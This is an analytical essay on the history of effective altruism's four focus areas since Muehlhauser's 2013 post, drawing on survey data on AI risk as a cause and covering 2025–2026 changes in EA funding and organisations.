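Muehlhauser had in effect answered this criticism when he explained that he left out environmentalism because he was recording what effective altruists had chosen. The criticism applies more strongly to the handbook, where the same text appeared under a question about which cause to pursue.

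In May 2016 the blogger Ozy Brennan published *Missing Cause Areas*, which *Effective altruism as global catastrophe mitigation* quotes at length. Brennan thought poverty would have been on any such list, since other philosophers would have made the case if Singer hadn't. The other causes seemed more accidental. Animals were included because Singer had also written *Animal Liberation* and had brought many of his readers into effective altruism. Brennan attributed the inclusion of existential risk "solely" to Yudkowsky. Brennan doubted that choosing global poverty plus the "pet issues" of popular recruiters would eliminate blind spots. The most obvious blind spot was again politics, which fell between "buy bed nets" and "literally build God".

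"Solely" is too strong. According to the *Timeline of effective altruism*, Bostrom published *Astronomical Waste* in 2003 and founded FHI in 2005, so someone other than Yudkowsky had already made an academic case for the long-term future. But Brennan was describing personal experience of how people in the movement had come to care about the subject, and may well have been right about that. The origin of an interest doesn't show that it is misguided, and Brennan considered all three causes important but objected to the method that produced the list.

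Ian David Moss, who wrote about the arts, raised a different objection that September. He wanted effective altruists to help people do more good within whatever cause they already cared about. He pointed out that Animal Charity Evaluators and MIRI already worked this way, and asked whether the animal charities would close if someone proved that Friendly AI was the best cause. He argued that estimates of impact were so uncertain that it was unwise to bet on one or two causes. Cotton-Barratt's case for a range of causes does not extend to Moss's proposal, because uncertainty is a reason to support several causes that might be best, not every cause that somebody is attached to.

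On 8 June 2018, in *Effective altruism as global catastrophe mitigation*, Evan Gaensbauer reported a joke among effective altruists that they got the four areas from one blog post. Muehlhauser had written a description, the joke went, and "we all took it as a prescription". This is hearsay. It shows that by 2018 some people in the movement found the story believable enough to be funny, but it doesn't identify anyone who chose a cause because of the post.

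Gaensbauer didn't fully believe it either. In the next sentence of the post, Gaensbauer wrote that the major focus areas "aren't that historically contingent", and cited Hutchinson's beneficiaries in support, while complaining that her scheme conveniently justified whatever the movement already did. To improve on it, Gaensbauer borrowed Bostrom's definition of a global catastrophe, which measures a risk by how many it affects, how badly, and how probably. If the definition is extended to disasters already under way, such as infectious disease, and to animal victims, everything on the list qualifies. But climate change, heart disease and ageing also qualify, and none of them had its own heading, so the definition is too broad to explain why the movement settled on these areas.

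Others doubted whether "cause area" was a sensible unit. *Why cause area as the unit of analysis* credits Cotton-Barratt with pointing out in 2014 that the term has at least two meanings. Hutchinson's causes were groups of beneficiaries. GiveWell had proposed a narrower definition in 2013, in which a cause is a set of problems whose specialists are likely to deal with each other and need overlapping knowledge. The long-term future is several causes under that definition, since someone who tracks asteroids needs to know very little about AI.

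The philosopher Michael Plant went further in his thesis, *Doing good badly*. He argued that one cause is more promising than another only if it has more cost-effective interventions. On this view, ranking poverty above animal suffering requires comparing specific interventions, such as bed nets and a campaign for hens. One reply was that grouping projects into broad areas still saves work. Someone who comes to doubt that extra future lives are valuable will want to lower their rating of most long-term future projects together, and someone choosing a career often has to pick a field long before knowing which project in it is best.

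### Would the list have appeared without the post?

The organisations that Muehlhauser sorted all existed before he wrote the post, and the idea of sorting altruism by who benefits is much older. In an essay from the 1990s that Carey reprinted, Singer quoted the nineteenth-century historian W. H. Lecky on a circle of concern that grows from the family to the nation, then to humanity and finally to animals. Lecky did not include future people, but Singer and MacAskill did in 2015, when they traced effective altruism to earlier arguments for giving moral weight to "distant strangers, future people and non-human animals". They thus derived three of the four areas from moral philosophy, without mentioning Muehlhauser's post.

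Finding an earlier list with all four headings would settle much of the question. In a 2018 retrospective, Gaensbauer named Muehlhauser's post and no predecessor. Because people seldom look for the source of a joke, this is weak evidence that the post was the first.

Three of the headings would very probably have become standard without Muehlhauser. Each had organisations, donors and a philosophical argument behind it, and anyone summarising the movement would have had to mention them. The EA Funds fit this explanation well, because the Centre built them around people who were already choosing grants.

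Of the four headings, "Meta" depends most on a particular way of drawing up the list. It names a kind of work and not a beneficiary, so Hutchinson's reasoning would never have produced it. It was also the least stable heading. Cotton-Barratt recast it as a means to the other three, Hutchinson dropped it, and one of her commenters spoke of the "EA Big Three". If everyone had simply been copying Muehlhauser, they would have been more likely to keep all four. On the other hand, several of the movement's organisations fitted under no other heading, and the Centre, which was one of them, had an obvious reason to include a fund that could support it.

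The best testimony that the post influenced anyone came later, in two comments on the EA Forum's copy of *Four focus areas of effective altruism*. In January 2022 Max Dalton, who said he hadn't reread the post, called it a great summary and an important piece of the movement's history, but expressed some hesitation about "quite how canonical this has become". That July a user named DonyChristie judged the post probably good on balance but harmful in one way, because it had helped create the impression that no other focus areas existed when effective altruists could have been looking for causes nobody had thought of yet. Unlike the joke, DonyChristie's comment is a first-hand report of how the post affected one reader's thinking. However, DonyChristie was recalling events from up to nine years earlier, attributed much of the effect to "my own psychology", and said only that talk of "the four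 cause areas of EA" *may* have begun with Muehlhauser.

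## AI risk and the four areas from 2019 to 2026

In the survey behind Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, effective altruists had to pick one top cause from the movement's "traditional" areas: global poverty, animal welfare, meta, the long-term future and "other". The first four are Muehlhauser's areas. The long-term future came first, with 40.8%.

### AI risk in the EA Surveys

When the same respondents rated narrower causes one at a time, global poverty received the most "top priority" ratings, followed by climate change and then AI risk. Global poverty still led when Rethink Charity combined AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks. The long-term future probably overtook it in the forced choice because people whose favourite cause had no heading of its own had to choose another. Of those who rated climate change a top priority, 46% chose the long-term future,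 the only heading under which Muehlhauser had mentioned climate change.

Of the people who rated AI risk a top priority, 85% chose the long-term future, so most of them still put AI where Muehlhauser had. The share was almost as high as the 87% of people prioritizing global poverty who chose the global poverty option. But the long-term option's full name was "Long Term Future/Catastrophic and Existential Risk Reduction", so someone who feared an AI catastrophe in their own lifetime could pick it without considering the distant future. The only other options for AI were "meta" and "other".

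Many supporters of the long-term future had first prioritised another cause. Of the 1,944 people who answered a question about changing causes, 42% had a different priority from the one they joined with. Among those who named their old cause, 57% named global poverty. Rethink Charity didn't ask for their new cause, so it used a question that made people choose one broad cause. Slightly more than half of those who had switched chose the long-term future. Ratings of narrower causes suggest that people moved to a range of them. AI risk was the most common top priority among those who had started with global poverty, but most of them favoured something else.

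After adjusting for other differences, Rethink Charity found that members of LessWrong, where the post first appeared, were about 20 percentage points more likely than non-members to choose the long-term future. Its model explained only about 15% of the variation in people's choices.

By the 2024 survey, AI risk had caught up with global health. Of the roughly 1,850 people who rated the causes, 35% called AI risk a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty and 21% for animal welfare. According to Ballan's summary, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, AI risk and animal welfare were the only causes whose ratings had risen steadily since the surveys first included them.

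Respondents also allocated the movement's resources, on average assigning 36.6% to near-term causes that help people, 35.0% to longtermist causes, 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals and 10.0% to everything else. These averages add up to nearly 106%, so they are only a rough guide. Highly engaged respondents assigned 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term causes that help people, while less engaged respondents assigned 29.7% to longtermist causes and 45.8% to near-term causes that help people.

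All of these figures come from people who chose to respond, and nobody knows what the whole movement looks like. Sleegers's *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) invited readers to fill in the survey and pass on the link. The survey team suspects that the survey reaches a smaller share of less engaged people. Those people favour global health, so a survey that reached more of them would probably put AI risk second. Participation also fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2024, so some of the change in average opinion may reflect who stopped answering.

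There seems to be no newer survey in the series. David Moss, who leads the survey work at Rethink Priorities, gives December 2025 as the publication date for the results on causes, a year after Sleegers's invitation. The answers therefore show what people thought before the rapid AI progress of 2025 and 2026.

### Does AI risk depend on longtermism?

Longtermism is the later name for the view that effects on the very long-term future are a key moral priority, or the chief one. Muehlhauser's placement of AI under the long-term future made most sense while the technology seemed decades away, as it did in the surveys he cited in 2014. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) wrote that many experts now thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years. If it does, most of the people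 whom dangerous AI would kill are already alive.

In February 2022, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda argued in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* that effective altruists should stop opening their pitches with the moral importance of future generations. He thought most of what longtermists wanted people to do was justified if AI had at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within his lifetime and engineered pandemics had at least a 0.1% chance.

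The arithmetic supports Nanda's argument if the work is reasonably effective. If the risk is 1% and a project removes a thousandth of it, the chance of extinction falls by 1 in 100,000, which saves an expected 80,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. If bed nets would save 1,000 lives for the same money, the project saves 80 times as many, even without counting people not yet born. If the project removes only a millionth of the risk, it saves an expected 80 people, fewer than the nets would. Nanda's argument avoids a disputed ethical premise but depends on two disputed estimates: how large the risk is and how much anyone can reduce it.

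In April 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He argued that longtermists and thoughtful people who cared only about the near future would rarely disagree about what to do, because an AI catastrophe might kill his readers and everyone they knew. He thought that asking the public to accept a philosophy about the far future first would put people off needlessly. He acknowledged that the two groups might disagree in some cases, such as slightly faster economic growth that compounds over centuries, or a gradual improvement in a civilisation's values.

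Those exceptions are close to what Beckstead meant by trajectory change, which he thought might matter most. Another exception is how long to delay AI, which the two groups could disagree about even if they agree that it is dangerous. Someone who counts only living people has to consider those who will die during each year of delay, whereas on Bostrom's view a delay of centuries would be worthwhile if it made the future even slightly safer. Longtermism therefore affects what people would give up to reduce AI risk much more than it affects whether they work on it.

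A reader of the 2024 survey results asked again why AI risk should count as longtermist when so many people expected the danger within ten years. The survey team replied that it hadn't classified any cause that way. But it had checked whether supporters of AI work were giving to the near-term categories, and found that people who rated AI risk highly gave nearly twice as much to the longtermist category and less to the near-term ones. They were also more likely to agree that the impact on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good.

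The first finding is weak evidence about motives, because the category was labeled "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", and someone worried only about people alive today would have had reason to choose it. The second is better evidence, because respondents had to agree or disagree with the moral claim itself. In this sample the two beliefs tended to go together, but that doesn't show that people needed one to reach the other. Between 2022 and 2024, average agreement with the longtermist statement fell slightly while ratings of AI risk rose, so at least some of the growth in support for AI work probably had other causes. News about AI is the obvious candidate.

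### AI safety as a field of its own

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) described AI safety as a field with its own momentum and institutions, and said its groups were often displacing EA groups on university campuses. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) He listed the movement's main causes as global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biorisk and "meta". Three of these match Muehlhauser's areas under other names, and AI safety and biorisk replace his fourth, the long-term future.

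MacAskill had encountered two reactions to the growth of AI safety. Some people, many of them heavily involved in AI work, thought effective altruism was a "legacy movement" that would fade away, and didn't mind. Others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He proposed that the movement work on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including but not limited to preventing an AI takeover.

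His illustrative list has 16 entries, 11 of them new. They include the welfare and rights of AI systems, the character that developers give them, AI-driven persuasion, coups by people who control AI, and the governance of space. He wanted about 15% of the movement's people working outside the classic causes at first and 30% or more later. He also wanted work on global health and animal welfare to continue.

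He argued that these problems were about as important as technical alignment and far more neglected. He estimated that a new technical safety researcher could earn around $1 million a year at some employers, including shares, while there were hardly any ways into most of the new areas. He conceded that anyone who thinks an AI takeover very likely will see little point in the rest of the list. He also conceded that the new areas have few organisations that could take people on, which reminded him of AI takeover risk in about 2014.

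MacAskill also thought it was a mistake to treat "AI" as a cause area. He saw it as a set of predictions that matter for almost any cause, so that someone in global development should be asking how the poor could benefit from the AI transition. This challenges the 2013 list more fundamentally than adding new headings does, because Muehlhauser sorted three of his areas by who benefits, and AI affects everybody.

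Donors face a version of the same dispute. They can fund AI safety directly, or fund effective altruism as a whole in the hope that it will send good people into AI safety and other fields. Direct funding reaches people who have no interest in the movement and avoids tying them to its reputation. The movement was badly damaged when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and a court later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud, as eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) recounts.

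The case for funding the movement is that its members are unusually willing to look for what everyone else has missed. MacAskill reported that colleagues thought such people did much more valuable work even within AI safety. He couldn't publish many of his examples, so he quoted a list of prominent AI researchers who had some connection with effective altruism. The list shows that the movement helped supply the field with people, but not that the connection made them better at their jobs.

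In 2025, 80,000 Hours, one of the movement's best-known organisations, announced that it would concentrate on helping people work towards a good transition to AGI. It still gives career advice, which is why Muehlhauser listed it under meta effective altruism in 2013, but the advice now focuses mostly on AI.

### Funds and money in 2026

On 11 August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the four funds that the Centre for Effective Altruism had opened in 2017, announced that it was closing. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explained why in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He and the other managers had work they considered more valuable, other funders had moved into AI safety, and the grants he liked best often created legal difficulties for the Centre. The new AI fund's team chose a new name so that donors would judge it on its own record. None of this was a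 rejection of longtermism, but according to a footnote, the old fund had a broadly longtermist remit and in practice had been mostly about AI risk for several years.

EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. In the launch announcement, EA Funds prioritized technical AI safety and AI governance, and left a small share for subjects such as the possible sentience of digital minds. The new fund will pay for work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where AI is involved. Donors on the EA Funds website still choose between four areas: animal welfare, EA infrastructure, global health and development, and transformative AI, which took the place of the long-term future.

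The change left a gap for donors who worry about other catastrophes. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that the two funds the organisation had relied on to spend such donations were both closing. The organisation approached eight possible replacements for evaluation and found only one ready, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. It will therefore hold back at least part of the money it receives from October until it has evaluated more funds in early 2027.

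Coefficient Giving also separates AI from the rest of the long-term future. On its website, it lists a Navigating Transformative AI Fund alongside funds for global catastrophic risks and for global health and wellbeing. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. Biosecurity, which it counts separately, received $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

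Funding for poverty reduction has kept pace with funding for AI safety so far. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November 2026, in a report carried by eNCA, that AI safety gets the most emphasis but that global health has for many years received "much more money than AI". Coefficient Giving's own figures show a smaller gap. In *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), the foundation counted over $400 million in grants for people and farm animals together, not far above what it committed to AI safety in 2025. For 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which roughly matches its AI spending, but it called the increase a one-off. Robinson was speaking of the whole movement, which includes GiveWell's many other donors, so he may still be right.

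The foundation is spending faster on both because it expects other donors to follow, many of them with money from AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a projection by the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. Anthropic did so that November. Stan pointed out that, awkwardly, the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies would come to depend on their value.

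### Muehlhauser and the organisations on his list

Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 to work for GiveWell on the project that became Open Philanthropy, where he later led grantmaking on AI governance. He was still making grants there in 2026, by which time it was called Coefficient Giving. The organization credits him and a colleague, Catherine Brewer, with recommending $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress.

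Muehlhauser returned to the subject of the post in *Effective altruism as I see it* (2022), where he treats effective altruism as two connected projects. The intellectual project is to work out, with evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good, and the practical one is to act on the answers. He describes them as projects "that some people are excited about but most people aren't", and stresses that they don't oblige people to spend everything they have on others, or even to spend what they do set aside for others as effectively as possible.

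In 2013 Muehlhauser started with a group of people whose shared traits included a readiness to change their own lives. Under the 2022 account, a person can take part with a fraction of their time or money. A cause qualifies if careful reasoning supports it, even if no one at a conference has adopted it. Environmentalism, which he left out of the 2013 post, would have to meet that standard instead. The two texts don't contradict each other, because the post never claimed that its four areas followed from the definition.

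Most of the organisations Muehlhauser sorted into the four areas are still running, but several now work beyond the one he put them in. The main one to close was the Future of Humanity Institute, which shut down after 19 years, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Oxford University shuts down Elon Musk’s favored transhumanist institute* (2024). Good Ventures, which he listed under poverty reduction, has moved furthest from its original area. GiveWell now describes it as the largest funder of Coefficient Giving, so it is also a leading source of money for AI safety.

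| Organisation | Area in the 2013 post | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | Poverty reduction | Still recommends global health programmes, with $1 billion from Coefficient Giving for 2026 |
| Good Ventures | Poverty reduction | Largest funder of Coefficient Giving, which supports global health, farm animals, biosecurity and AI safety |
| Giving What We Can | Poverty reduction | Runs a donation platform that also covers catastrophic risks |
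| 80,000 Hours | Meta effective altruism | Has concentrated on AI since 2025 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Long-term future | Oxford University closed it on 16 April 2024 |
| MIRI | Long-term future | Turned in 2024 from technical research to persuading the public and governments to halt the development of superintelligence |
| Effective Animal Activism | Animal suffering | Became Animal Charity Evaluators |
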